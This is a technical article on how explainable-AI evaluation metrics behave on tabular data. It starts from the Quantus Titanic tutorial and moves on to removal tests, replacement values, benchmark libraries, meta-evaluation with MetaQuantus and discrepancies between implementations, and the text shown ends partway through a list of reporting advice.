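A row of a table has far fewer values than a picture or a recording, and its columns hold different kinds of data. One column may hold an age, the next a price, and the next three may together encode a single category. The Titanic tutorial that comes with Quantus shows how this affects an evaluation score.

### Two scores for the Titanic

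The Quantus tutorial trains a network to predict which Titanic passengers survived. It uses seven facts about each of 1,309 people: age, fare, number of siblings or spouses aboard, number of parents or children aboard, ticket class, sex and port of embarkation. Class, sex and port are categories, so the tutorial converts them into one-hot columns, one 0/1 column for each possible value. Class takes three columns, sex two and port three, which makes 12 with the four numeric columns.

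The network is small, with layers of 12, 8 and 2 neurons. It classifies 77% of the 393 test passengers correctly, while predicting death for everyone would be right about 62% of the time. The tutorial explains its predictions with Integrated Gradients and computes two metrics:

- Complexity, the entropy of the attribution shares, is 1.31 out of a possible 2.48.
- MPRT, which compares attributions before and after scrambling the network's weights, gives a mean rank correlation of 0.94.

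The developers present these numbers as a demonstration and draw no conclusions from them. The following analysis of the tutorial's code and data is not a published finding.

### Why 0.94 is hard to read

A low correlation is good in MPRT. Much of the 0.94 correlation comes from the way the table is encoded, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that Integrated Gradients hardly reacted to the scrambling.

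Integrated Gradients computes

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × (average gradient for feature i on the path from x⁰ to x)

where x⁰ is the blank input. The tutorial doesn't specify a blank input, and Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page gives zero as the default. If xᵢ is also 0, the bracket is 0 and so is the attribution, whatever the weights are.

Every passenger has at least five such columns. A man in third class has a 0 for "female", the two other classes and at least two ports. If he has no relatives aboard, which is common in this data, his two family counts are also 0.

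The tutorial takes absolute values, so these columns share the bottom of the ranking before and after the scrambling. The table shows the average rank correlation this produces when the remaining columns are ordered randomly.

| Passenger | Columns fixed at 0 | Other columns in random order | Same, but age and fare stay in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives of both kinds aboard | 5 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
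| No relatives aboard | 7 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The last column matters because the tutorial doesn't rescale age and fare, which average 30 and 33, while an active one-hot column is 1. In a first-layer neuron, a column's contribution is its value times its weight, so when the weights are random, age and fare will usually contribute the most. Measuring age in months would make it dominate the scrambled network even more.

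An explainer could therefore score about 0.94 even if scrambling the weights completely reordered its nonzero attributions. An explainer that ignored the weights might get the same score. The attributions could also stay similar because the tutorial scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the other two trained. A user could tell these possibilities apart by leaving out the columns that are 0, or by comparing the score with that of randomly reordered nonzero attributions.

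The zeros affect Complexity too. For a passenger with no relatives aboard, only five columns can receive any attribution, so the maximum score is 1.61. A score of 1.31 is 81% of that maximum, which means the explanation is quite spread out. The same score is only 53% of the maximum for all 12 columns, which would suggest a fairly concentrated explanation.

### Removing one column at a time

The tutorial doesn't run a removal test, but Quantus would accept one. Take a man aged 30 who paid £8 for a third-class ticket and travelled alone. His 12 values are 30, 8, three 1s and seven 0s. If Quantus's named replacement values follow the usual conventions, they have these effects:

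| Replacement | Number written | "Male" column | Age column |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black" (lowest value in the row) | 0 | 0, so he has no sex | 0, a newborn |
| "white" (highest value in the row) | 30 | 30 | 30, unchanged |
| "mean" (average of the row) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 years |

The average of 3.4 mixes years, pounds and yes-or-no answers, so it has no meaning in any column. Zero is no better, because it changes nothing in seven of the 12 steps. It also can't test whether travelling alone affected the prediction, since the family counts are already 0.

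Replacing values with their column's average keeps the units consistent but doesn't work for categories. The average of a 0/1 column such as "male" is a fraction, such as 0.6, which isn't a valid value for any passenger. Even if the test replaces "male" with a valid value, "female" has to change too, and a test that handles the columns separately doesn't change it.

Values that are each valid in their own column can still be implausible together. If the test changes the man's class from third to first but leaves his fare at £8, the new row probably doesn't match any real passenger. The network's output for that row may reflect how it handles unusual rows rather than how much it relied on class.

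In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) studied removal tests on tabular data, running 1,350 experiments with five datasets and three explainers. They recommend treating each categorical variable as one feature. They rank it by the sum of the attributions of its one-hot columns, and remove it by switching its value to another valid category, such as the most common one. The difference can be large in a dataset such as Adult, which covers personal incomes, because its eight categorical features make up most of the encoded columns. With this treatment, the curves of model performance became smoother.

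The most common category is still an imperfect replacement. At least half of the Titanic passengers travelled third class, so replacing a passenger's class with the most common one often changes nothing. Hameed and colleagues also tried random draws from the column and, as a harsher test, a random choice among the other categories.

They add three checks that would suit any removal test on a table:

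- A model trained on shuffled labels shows how low performance can fall from lost information alone. A drop below this level suggests that the altered rows are off-distribution.
- Four columns of random noise, added before training, show which attributions are too small to matter.
- A random order of removal gives a baseline for the whole curve.

A Quantus user can group the encoded columns of each categorical feature by moving the encoding into the model. The wrapped model takes the seven original features, with categories as code numbers, and creates the 12 columns from them. Quantus then replaces each of the seven features as a whole. Gradients can't pass through the code numbers, so the user has to compute attributions for the 12 columns and add up those that belong to the same original feature. Quantus' *Tutorial Explore Explanation Wrappers* confirms that the library accepts precomputed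 explanations, so the user can pass in these sums.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

A test can draw many replacement values and average the results instead of using one fixed replacement. It can draw from the whole column and ignore the rest of the row (a marginal draw), or draw values that fit the rest of the row (a conditional draw). A marginal draw might put the man with the £8 ticket in first class, while a conditional draw would nearly always put him in third class.

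The choice between marginal and conditional replacement can decide which attribution counts as correct. Suppose a model computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the row to be explained is (2, 2). If only x₂ is known, the expected value of x₁ is 0 under marginal replacement and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under conditional replacement.

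| Features that are known | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory, which average what each feature adds over both orders in which the two features can become known. Marginal replacement gives x₁ a value of 2 and x₂ a value of 0. Conditional replacement gives x₁ a value of (2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.1 and x₂ a value of (1.8 + 0)/2 = 0.9, although the model never uses x₂.

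In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) call marginal replacement interventional and conditional replacement observational, and recommend them for different purposes. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan needs marginal replacement, because the explanation should include only what the model used. A researcher studying which genes influence the response to a drug needs conditional replacement, because they want to learn about the data and are using the model only as a tool.

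Faithfulness metrics are meant to test an explanation of a model, which is a reason to use marginal replacement. However, marginal replacement can test the model on improbable rows. Conditional replacement avoids such rows, but it hides the effect of any feature that can be predicted from the others. It also requires a conditional distribution, which is unknown for real data and hard to estimate because even a large table may contain few people who share the same age, fare and port.

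Liu and colleagues avoid the last problem with synthetic data. Their library, XAI-Bench, can draw features from a multivariate normal distribution with a chosen correlation ρ between every pair. If the features split into a removed part 1 and a known part 2, the removed part follows another normal distribution, with mean

μ₁ + Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹(x₂ − μ₂)

where μ stands for the means and Σ for the blocks of the covariance matrix. In the example above, this reduces to 0.9 × 2. The library can therefore compute the expected outputs without guessing at the distribution, and compare attributions with true Shapley values.

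The table gives some results for a neural network at ρ = 0.5. Higher values are better in every column. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs for altered copies of a row. SHAPR is a version of SHAP for dependent features, and breakDown repeatedly picks the feature with the largest effect.

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Correlation with true Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
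| SHAPR | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.930 |
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.810 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.711 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | 0.562 | −0.127 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.004 |

BreakDown scores best on monotonicity but agrees least with the Shapley values. Monotonicity hardly distinguishes any explainer from random numbers, so scoring best on it is weak evidence that an explainer is good.

Liu and colleagues also found that explainers generally became less faithful as the correlation rose. On linear data, most scored above 0.9 when the features were independent, but LIME lost up to about 90% of its score at ρ = 0.99. Part of this decline may come from how the metrics define faithfulness. They use conditional replacement by default, and by that standard the attribution (2, 0) in the example above is wrong, although it describes the model exactly.

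XAI-Bench can also imitate a real table by copying its correlations. Liu and colleagues did this for a wine-quality dataset with 11 features and a forest-fire dataset with 12. Both have only continuous columns, so these experiments provide little evidence about one-hot columns.

### Tree models

Many models for tables are not neural networks. Boosted trees, such as those built by the XGBoost library, add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. According to the Quantus documentation, the library's explanation function takes a PyTorch or TensorFlow model, so a tree model needs a wrapper that can be called like a PyTorch model but passes each row to the trees and returns their probabilities.

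| Part of Quantus | With a wrapped tree model |
|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping, Faithfulness Correlation | Works, because it needs only outputs |
| Complexity, Sparseness | Works, because it needs only the attribution |
| Max-Sensitivity, Avg-Sensitivity | Works with explainers such as LIME or KernelShap |
| Gradient-based explainers | Fails, because the output moves in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere |
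| MPRT | Fails, because there are no layers of weights to scramble |
| Relative Representation Stability | Fails, because there is no internal layer to compare |
| Input Invariance | Fails, because there is no first layer to adjust |

Adebayo and colleagues' test with shuffled labels would suit trees better than MPRT, because it retrains the whole model instead of scrambling layers.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) show that Quantus metrics can be used on models other than neural networks. They applied five of the metrics to logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, using 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. Quantus lists Selectivity as applicable only to images, so they reshaped each row into a four-dimensional array in which each feature was a pixel.

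They grouped the results by model accuracy. The table shows the range of the group averages, with the sign of Faithfulness Estimate restored so that higher is better.

| Explainer | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Avg-Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| KernelShap | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.89 to 1.46 |
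| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

Feature ablation looks far more faithful than the other explainers on Faithfulness Estimate, but no different from them on the other metric. This is likely because, as Pereira and colleagues point out, feature ablation and Faithfulness Estimate use almost the same procedure, in which one feature at a time is replaced and the change in output is recorded.

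Sampling noise may also explain some of KernelShap's poor stability. The explainer used 200 random samples for each explanation, which is few for a dataset with hundreds of features, so its attributions could differ between two runs on the same row. Running it twice on unchanged inputs would show how much of the score is due to this noise.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that the complexity of a dataset affects explanation quality more than the model's accuracy does. Their strongest evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the Complexity score and the number of features. But the maximum possible score rises from 1.39 with 4 features to 7.48 with 1,776, so some correlation would appear even if the explanations were equally concentrated.

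### What counts as the correct attribution

Trees and neural networks rarely come with a known correct attribution, but a logistic regression has coefficients that can be read directly. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a library for tabular data, uses these coefficients as the correct attribution. It includes seven real datasets on credit, income, reoffending, diabetes and heart disease, with 768 to 102,209 rows and 7 to 23 features before encoding. Each dataset comes with a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network.

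OpenXAI also has a removal-like test that needs no correct answer. Its prediction gap on important features (PGI) is

PGI = E[abs(f(x) − f(x′))]

where x′ is the row with a little Gaussian noise added to the k features with the highest attributions, and E is the average over many such copies. A higher PGI is better. The gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds noise to all the other features instead, so lower is better. The library computes both for every k and reports the area under the curve.

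These are the results for logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit.

| Explainer | Rank correlation with the coefficients | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.098 |

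SHAP appears to be only slightly better than chance when judged against the model's coefficients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. SHAP values instead measure how much each feature contributed to one particular output, so a feature with a large coefficient and a value near zero ranks high by coefficient and low by SHAP value.

The prediction gap doesn't resolve this question, because adding equal noise to every feature also measures sensitivity, as Picard and colleagues proved for linear models. Integrated Gradients, like SHAP, normally reports contributions, so its perfect agreement with the coefficients implies that OpenXAI runs it without the final multiplication by the input.

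On neural networks, where no coefficients are available, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were also among the best on PGI.

OpenXAI also compares scores between groups of people, which Quantus doesn't do. On the Adult income data, explanations from SHAP and gradient times input differed in quality between men and women. For an organisation that has to explain decisions to the people affected, this gap could matter more than a small difference in the overall average.

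Agarwal and colleagues object to the synthetic data in XAI-Bench because an accurate model may rely on columns that are merely correlated with the ones that generated the labels. Their generator makes all columns independent within each of several well-separated clusters. They prove that the most accurate possible model must then use the intended columns. The proof doesn't cover less accurate models, and the method works by removing the dependence between columns that makes real tables difficult.

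In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) remove the doubt about how the model behaves by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network shows a single known behaviour. The table gives the mean squared error of four explainers on these networks, where lower is better.

| Behaviour | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value sampling | KernelShap | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
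| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A category cancels a number's effect | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.175 |
| A category changes a number's weight | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| A value of 0 matters | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11.899 |

The last row shows the Titanic problem in its simplest form. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of 0, which is very informative for a medical model. Gradient times input fails here because it multiplies the gradient by 0, so the feature gets an attribution of 0. Integrated Gradients can succeed only if its baseline for that feature isn't 0, but the Titanic tutorial uses a baseline of 0.

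Even a fully known model doesn't always have one correct attribution. Suppose a credit score equals the salary for young people and three times the salary for old people. An old person with a salary of 2 gets a score of 6. One convention assigns all 6 points to the salary. Shapley values, starting from a young person with no salary, assign 4 to the salary and 2 to the age group. The gradient methods have zero error, which suggests that XAI-Units uses the first convention. The error of 0.073 for Shapley value sampling may therefore reflect a difference in definitions.

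Hand-built models are more clearly useful for finding faults in software. One of the networks has features that add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features no attribution, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the wrong layer. Applying it to the right layer reduced the error to 0.

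### Comparing the libraries

Unlike XAI-Units, *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) is built around real tables, which have no known correct attributions to compare against. The library covers every step from preparing the data to ranking the explainers and supports XGBoost directly.

| Library | Tables included | Models | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | 7 real, 1 synthetic | Logistic regression, neural network | 11 metrics, also by group |
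| XAI-Bench | Synthetic, with adjustable correlation | Linear regression, decision tree, neural network | 5 metrics, including true Shapley values |
| BEExAI | 53 real | 7 kinds, including XGBoost | 9 metrics and a random control |
| XAI-Units | Synthetic, one behaviour each | Hand-built and trained networks | Mostly error against a known attribution |

In the BEExAI benchmark, Shapley value sampling ranked first on four faithfulness metrics for more than 59% of the datasets with neural networks, while no other explainer exceeded 12%. OpenXAI found the reverse for SHAP. The two libraries use different versions of SHAP, but the conflicting results probably have more to do with how features are replaced. BEExAI sets them to zero, which favours explainers that report contributions.

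Sithakoul and colleagues chose zero because it tends to bring a neural network's output close to zero. That reason doesn't apply to XGBoost, where a zero falls on one side of each threshold. They also rescaled the columns by rank. If this spreads each column from 0 to 1, zero is the column's lowest value, so "removing" a diamond's weight by setting it to zero gives the diamond the lowest weight in the data.

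None of the four libraries replaces Quantus, which has more metrics. One could reasonably check an explainer on XAI-Units first, test it on correlated columns with XAI-Bench, and then run Quantus on the real model with a suitable replacement. XAI-Bench is still in use. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses three of its synthetic datasets to test a network designed to be interpretable.

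### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on a large number of tables. It can then use the rows with known answers in a new table to predict the answer for a row without one, with no further training. Recent work builds the explanation into such models, which changes what needs to be evaluated.

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces ShapPFN, which returns a prediction and its attributions together. The attributions agree closely with those of KernelShap (R² = 0.963) and take 0.06 seconds instead of 610. However, this agreement measures only how well ShapPFN matches KernelShap, including any errors that arise when KernelShap's replacement values create impossible passengers.

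*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions without access to the model that made the predictions. Its evaluation on 11 datasets compares it with explainers that each learned from 2 to 10 SHAP examples. Such a method has a basic limit when columns depend on each other. If two columns are always equal, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second make identical predictions, so the data cannot show which column matters. Only a test that alters one column and runs the model again, as faithfulness metrics do, can distinguish the two models.

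### Needs still unmet

Quantus has no setting for treating several columns as one categorical variable. Users can work around this by moving the encoding into the model, but that takes some programming, and each user has to decide what a valid replacement is. An option to pass groups of columns would solve most of this if every removal test ranked and replaced the columns in a group together.

Missing values complicate removal tests. The Titanic tutorial fills missing ages with the average, 29.88 years, and fills so many that the median is also 29.88. For these passengers, replacing age with the average changes nothing, and any attribution for "age" is for a filled-in value. Whether an age is missing may also be informative, for example if survivors were more likely to have their ages recorded. XGBoost accepts rows with missing values and learns which branch they should take, so a removal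 test could leave the value out, but this is only meaningful for columns that had missing values during training.

Quantus assumes that each input has a class label, which doesn't fit models that predict a number, such as a price. Sithakoul and colleagues list it as supporting only classification. BEExAI covers regression. It ranks features by absolute attribution and measures the absolute change in the prediction, because removing a feature can raise or lower a price. Opposite effects can still cancel out. Suppose size adds 50 to a predicted house price, a poor location subtracts 40 and a garden adds 5. Removing size and location, the two highest-ranked features, changes the prediction by only 10, while removing size and the garden changes it by 55.

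| Order of removal | Distance from the original prediction | Mean | Sum of the first two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By absolute value: size, location, garden | 50, 10, 15 | 25 | 90 |
| By signed value: size, garden, location | 50, 55, 15 | 40 | 55 |

The signed order gets the higher distance, which should indicate a better order, even though the location matters eight times as much as the garden. Sithakoul and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer results on a dataset of diamond prices, but the example shows that they don't always. Adding up the individual steps, as Jang and colleagues do for time series, gives the absolute order the better score.

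Finally, correlations over the features of one row are already noisy with 12 columns. Grouping the Titanic columns properly makes them noisier because only seven features remain. Two unrelated rankings of seven features have a correlation of 0.71 or more about 4% of the time, so a high score for a single passenger proves little.

The small number of features also allows a better test, which would be impossible for an image or a long recording. Seven features have 128 subsets, so 128 runs of the model cover every combination of removed and retained features for a passenger, given one set of replacement values. From those outputs, a user can calculate the removal score of all 5,040 orders and report what share of them score worse than the attribution's order.

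## How far the scores themselves can be trusted

Most Quantus metrics come from image research, so they should work best on images. Even on images, changing the replacement value changed the ranking of four explainers in an ImageNet demonstration by Hedström and colleagues. They describe such sensitivity to settings as well known in practice but not publicly recognised.

### One metric, 24 settings

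A Quantus tutorial from 2024 repeats this kind of experiment on a larger scale. It trains a small network to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, then scores three explainers on 100 pictures with Faithfulness Correlation. It does this under 24 settings, which combine four replacement values ("mean", "uniform", "black" and "white"), three subset sizes (1, 10 and 25 features) and two kinds of correlation. The table shows how often each explainer ranked first, second and third.

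| Explainer | Highest score | Middle | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Someone who wanted to recommend any of the three could find at least seven settings that put it first.

Besides the settings, chance may also affect the explainers' order. If chance alone determined it, each explainer would take each place about eight times, and the counts in the table are close to that. The tutorial calculates each correlation from only ten random subsets of features. Between unrelated quantities, such a correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.33, or 0.03 after averaging over 100 pictures. In one setting, the three explainers scored 0.003, −0.002 and −0.023, so a second run with the same setting could easily have reversed their order. Measuring the effect of a setting therefore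 requires knowing how much the score varies between runs with the same setting. Quantus uses 100 subsets by default, which would reduce that standard deviation from 0.03 to about 0.01.

### How MetaQuantus tests a metric

Fresz and colleagues describe this problem with two terms from psychological testing, reliability and validity. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not valid.

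Validity is hard to check without correct explanations to compare against, but reliability can be tested. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a library for this purpose, MetaQuantus. A good metric should give nearly the same score after a change that hardly affects the model's prediction, and a different score after a change that overturns it. MetaQuantus works in three steps:

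1. It makes slight and severe changes. One test adds noise to the input, for example between −0.001 and 0.001 for a slight change and between 0 and 1 for a severe one. The other multiplies the network's weights by random factors around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 2. A change counts as slight if the predicted class stays the same and as severe if it doesn't.
2. It recomputes the explanations and their scores, and compares them with the originals in four ways, described below.
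3. It averages the four results into one consistency score between 0 and 1.

| Change | What it compares | Value that goes into the average |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | Old and new scores | p, from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Slight | Order of the explainers | Share of ranks that stay the same |
| Severe | Old and new scores | 1 − p, from the same test |
| Severe | Old and new scores, one by one | Share of cases in which the new score is worse |

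The p-value is high when the old and new scores look alike. On ImageNet, one of the two tests gave Pixel-Flipping values of 0.515, 0.719, 1.000 and 0.863 in these four rows, an average of 0.774. The other test gave 0.623, so Pixel-Flipping's overall score was 0.698.

The definitions give reference points for these numbers. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. A metric that returned random numbers would therefore score 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.5 when ranking three explainers, or 0.46 overall. A metric that always returned the same number would score 0.5. Even a very good metric would usually score about 0.88, because its first row would also average 0.5.

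### Ten metrics on four image datasets

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues tested two metrics from each of five families on ImageNet, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a version of MNIST with photographic backgrounds. The table gives the ImageNet results for three explainers. I is the share of ranks that stayed the same after a slight change, and W is the share of scores that got worse after a severe change. Both are averaged over the two tests.

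| Family | Metric | Consistency score | I | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel-Flipping | 0.698 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.480 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Randomisation | MPRT | 0.697 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Randomisation | Random Logit | 0.604 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.636 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Complexity | Complexity | 0.562 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.615 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
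| Robustness | Max-Sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Localisation | Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.580 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Localisation | Pointing Game | 0.537 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

Faithfulness Correlation is barely distinguishable from a random number generator here, both in its total score and in both shares. This is consistent with the disordered results in the skin-lesion tutorial, which used the same metric. Pixel-Flipping belongs to the same family but has the highest total score, so a metric's family is a poor guide to its reliability.

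Most of the other metrics rank explainers consistently but react weakly when the model or the input is severely disrupted. Hedström and colleagues attribute the localisation metrics' weak reaction to large reference masks, since even scattered attributions mostly fall inside a mask that covers much of the image. The reaction was stronger on the digits with photographic backgrounds, where the masks are smaller. The Pointing Game is further limited because it records only hits and misses, and an unchanged result counts as a failure to react.

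A metric can also score low because of what it is meant to measure. The Complexity metric measures how concentrated an attribution is, and a ruined network need not produce less concentrated attributions. Averaged over all four datasets, the robustness and randomisation families did best and complexity did worst. The researchers suggest that repeated random sampling helps the first two.

The experiments included no time series or tables, which the researchers left for later work. The method needs only a model and a suitable kind of noise, but finding that noise is harder outside images. Adding 0.001 to a 0/1 column produces a row that can't exist, even if the prediction stays the same. In an electrocardiogram, independent noise at each time step doesn't resemble the slow drift that a loose electrode causes, so a metric could pass the test and still fail on realistic disturbances.

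A high consistency score also doesn't show that a metric is valid, as the researchers stress. Fresz and colleagues illustrate this with Focus, the mosaic metric. They ranked the explainers on each mosaic and measured how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. With a ResNet-50, α was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet, but it stayed below 0.6 with the smaller VGG-11. However, an explainer that marked a single pixel in the right part of every mosaic would get a perfect Focus score even though its explanations would be useless.

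### How often metrics disagree

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used 20 metrics to compare 17 explainers in a benchmark called LATEC. They used nine datasets and nine networks, with three of each for every data type: images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe an object's surface). This gave 7,560 combinations, about 327,000 attribution maps and 378,000 scores. LATEC has no time series or tables either, but it does include a change of data type, because the researchers had to adapt many image metrics to three-dimensional data.

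To check whether the metrics in one family gave each explainer similar ranks, a statistical test (Levene's test, at the 10% level) compared the spread of those ranks with the spread expected from random ranking. On images, the metrics agreed better than chance in a large majority of cases for KernelShap, Gradient SHAP and a SHAP variant of DeepLIFT. For feature occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM, the metrics agreed better than chance in only about 27% of cases.

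Random rankings would pass this test about 10% of the time, so 27% is weak, but better than chance. Some failures may come from the small number of metrics, since a test on only three or six ranks can easily miss real agreement.

Klein and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement between metrics did not depend substantially on the dataset, the network or whether the data were photographs, scans or point clouds. If a metric already disagrees with others on images, adapting it to time series is therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement by itself.

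Disagreement of this kind has affected published advice. Klein and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier comparisons and found contradictory conclusions about some explainers, including GradCAM. Their own results partly contradict the ROAR study by Hooker and colleagues, in which variants of SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than other methods. Klein and colleagues found that adding either one to an explainer did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness.

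Agreement between metrics can be misleading too. The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, yet they rated GradCAM and attention maps as more complex than maps that look much noisier. None of the three measures whether the marked pixels form a connected region, so adding a fourth metric of this kind would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Klein and colleagues combine metrics by ranking the explainers on each one separately and reporting the average rank with its standard deviation. Suppose one explainer ranks 5th on each of four metrics and another ranks 1st, 1st, 9th and 9th. Both have an average rank of 5, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 4 for the second. The second explainer does well or badly depending on which definition of quality the user cares about, which an average alone would hide.

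### Scoring an explanation against its reverse

A score of 0.6 means little to a user who doesn't know what other explanations of the same prediction would get. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose comparing each explanation with its own reverse. The reverse contains the same numbers, but the highest attribution goes to the feature that had the lowest, the second highest to the feature that had the second lowest, and so on. For example, (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). The Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is

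QGE = score of the explanation − score of its reverse

If higher scores are better, a positive QGE suggests that the explanation is better than average, and a value near zero suggests that the order of the features hardly matters. For a removal test, QGE uses the same subtraction as the symmetric relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues, apart from the sign. QGE extends this subtraction to other metrics, and Quantus implements it.

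In the earlier spike example, the explanation for the flat time series got the worst possible removal score of 1. The reverse of that explanation also scores 1, so the QGE is 0. The user can then see that the test was uninformative, instead of concluding that the explanation was bad.

Unlike the MetaQuantus and LATEC experiments, this study included tabular data. Its two tabular datasets, Avila and Glass, have only 10 and 9 features, so the researchers could score all 3,628,800 possible feature rankings for Avila and all 362,880 for Glass. They checked whether QGE puts explanations in the same order as the original Pixel-Flipping score. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.70 for Avila and 0.74 for Glass. A τ of 0.70 means that 85% of pairs are in the same order under both scores.

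The usual alternative, subtracting the score of one random explanation, gave only about 0.50 on both tables. It took more than six random explanations to match QGE, which needs just one extra evaluation.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to random explanations. We would expect a τ of 0.50 if each candidate explanation were compared with a different random one, which adds a different amount of chance variation to each score. Comparing all explainers with the same random explanation subtracts the same number from every score, so their order doesn't change.

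The benefit also varied between metrics. On ImageNet, QGE raised τ by about 0.10 to 0.14 over a single random explanation for Pixel-Flipping and by almost 0.4 for Faithfulness Estimate. The gain for Faithfulness Correlation was 0.01 or less, because its scores change from run to run and so the gap is not stable. For Sparseness and entropy, QGE is always zero, since reversing the order leaves the same set of numbers.

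Eiras-Franco and colleagues also ran MetaQuantus on the new scores. On one of two image datasets, Pixel-Flipping had a consistency score of 0.801 with QGE and 0.579 with a random explanation as the comparison. Most of the improvement came from a better reaction to severe changes. When a network is badly damaged, one order of removing pixels is about as good as another, so the gap between the two orders shrinks even if the raw score rises. Two localisation metrics hardly changed.

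QGE still depends on the replacement value, because both scores come from the same test. If the replacement favours one explainer, the gap between the scores will usually favour it too.

### The same name in different software

All of this assumes that an explainer's name always refers to the same calculation. Peter and colleagues tested this with electrocardiograms. They trained a network to distinguish right bundle branch block from healthy recordings, which it did with 97% accuracy, and explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients in two libraries. TSInterpret uses the version from Captum, and SIGN-XAI-2 uses the one from Zennit, another collection of explainers. Both runs started from an input of zeros and took 50 steps along the path.

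The two sets of attributions had a mean rank correlation of −0.14 over 443 test recordings, and no recording reached 0.5. In the example that Peter and colleagues plotted, only the Zennit version highlighted the condition's M-shaped pattern.

The two versions partly agreed on the highest attributions, but they ordered most of the recording differently. The overlap between their top 5% of values, measured as the shared values divided by all values in either group, was 0.26, compared with about 0.03 for two random selections.

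Peter and colleagues don't identify the cause. The Zennit version marks the M shape, but that doesn't prove it correct, because the network may have used something else. Checking Completeness in both libraries would be a more direct test, because a version of Integrated Gradients that clearly fails it doesn't match the method's definition.

The problem didn't affect plain gradients, feature occlusion, feature ablation or deconvolution, which gave identical results in different libraries once the settings matched. But Quantus can call both Captum and Zennit, so a paper that reports only "Integrated Gradients, evaluated with Quantus" leaves out which library computed the explanations, and that may matter more than the choice of metric.

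Metrics can also differ between libraries. Peter and colleagues could compare only one, the area under the ROC curve, which gave consistent values in Quantus and time_interpret. Implementing this standard statistic involves few choices, so the agreement is weak evidence that more complicated metrics would match. According to Peter and colleagues, an earlier survey of toolkits by Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, found that scores can vary substantially between implementations of a metric. The difference in the code can be as small as time_interpret's use of base-2 logarithms.

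### What a user can do

The simplest protection is to fix the settings before looking at any results and to report them with the scores. Every Quantus metric has a `get_params` property that lists its own settings. The user has to add the rest:

- the version of Quantus and the library that computed the attributions
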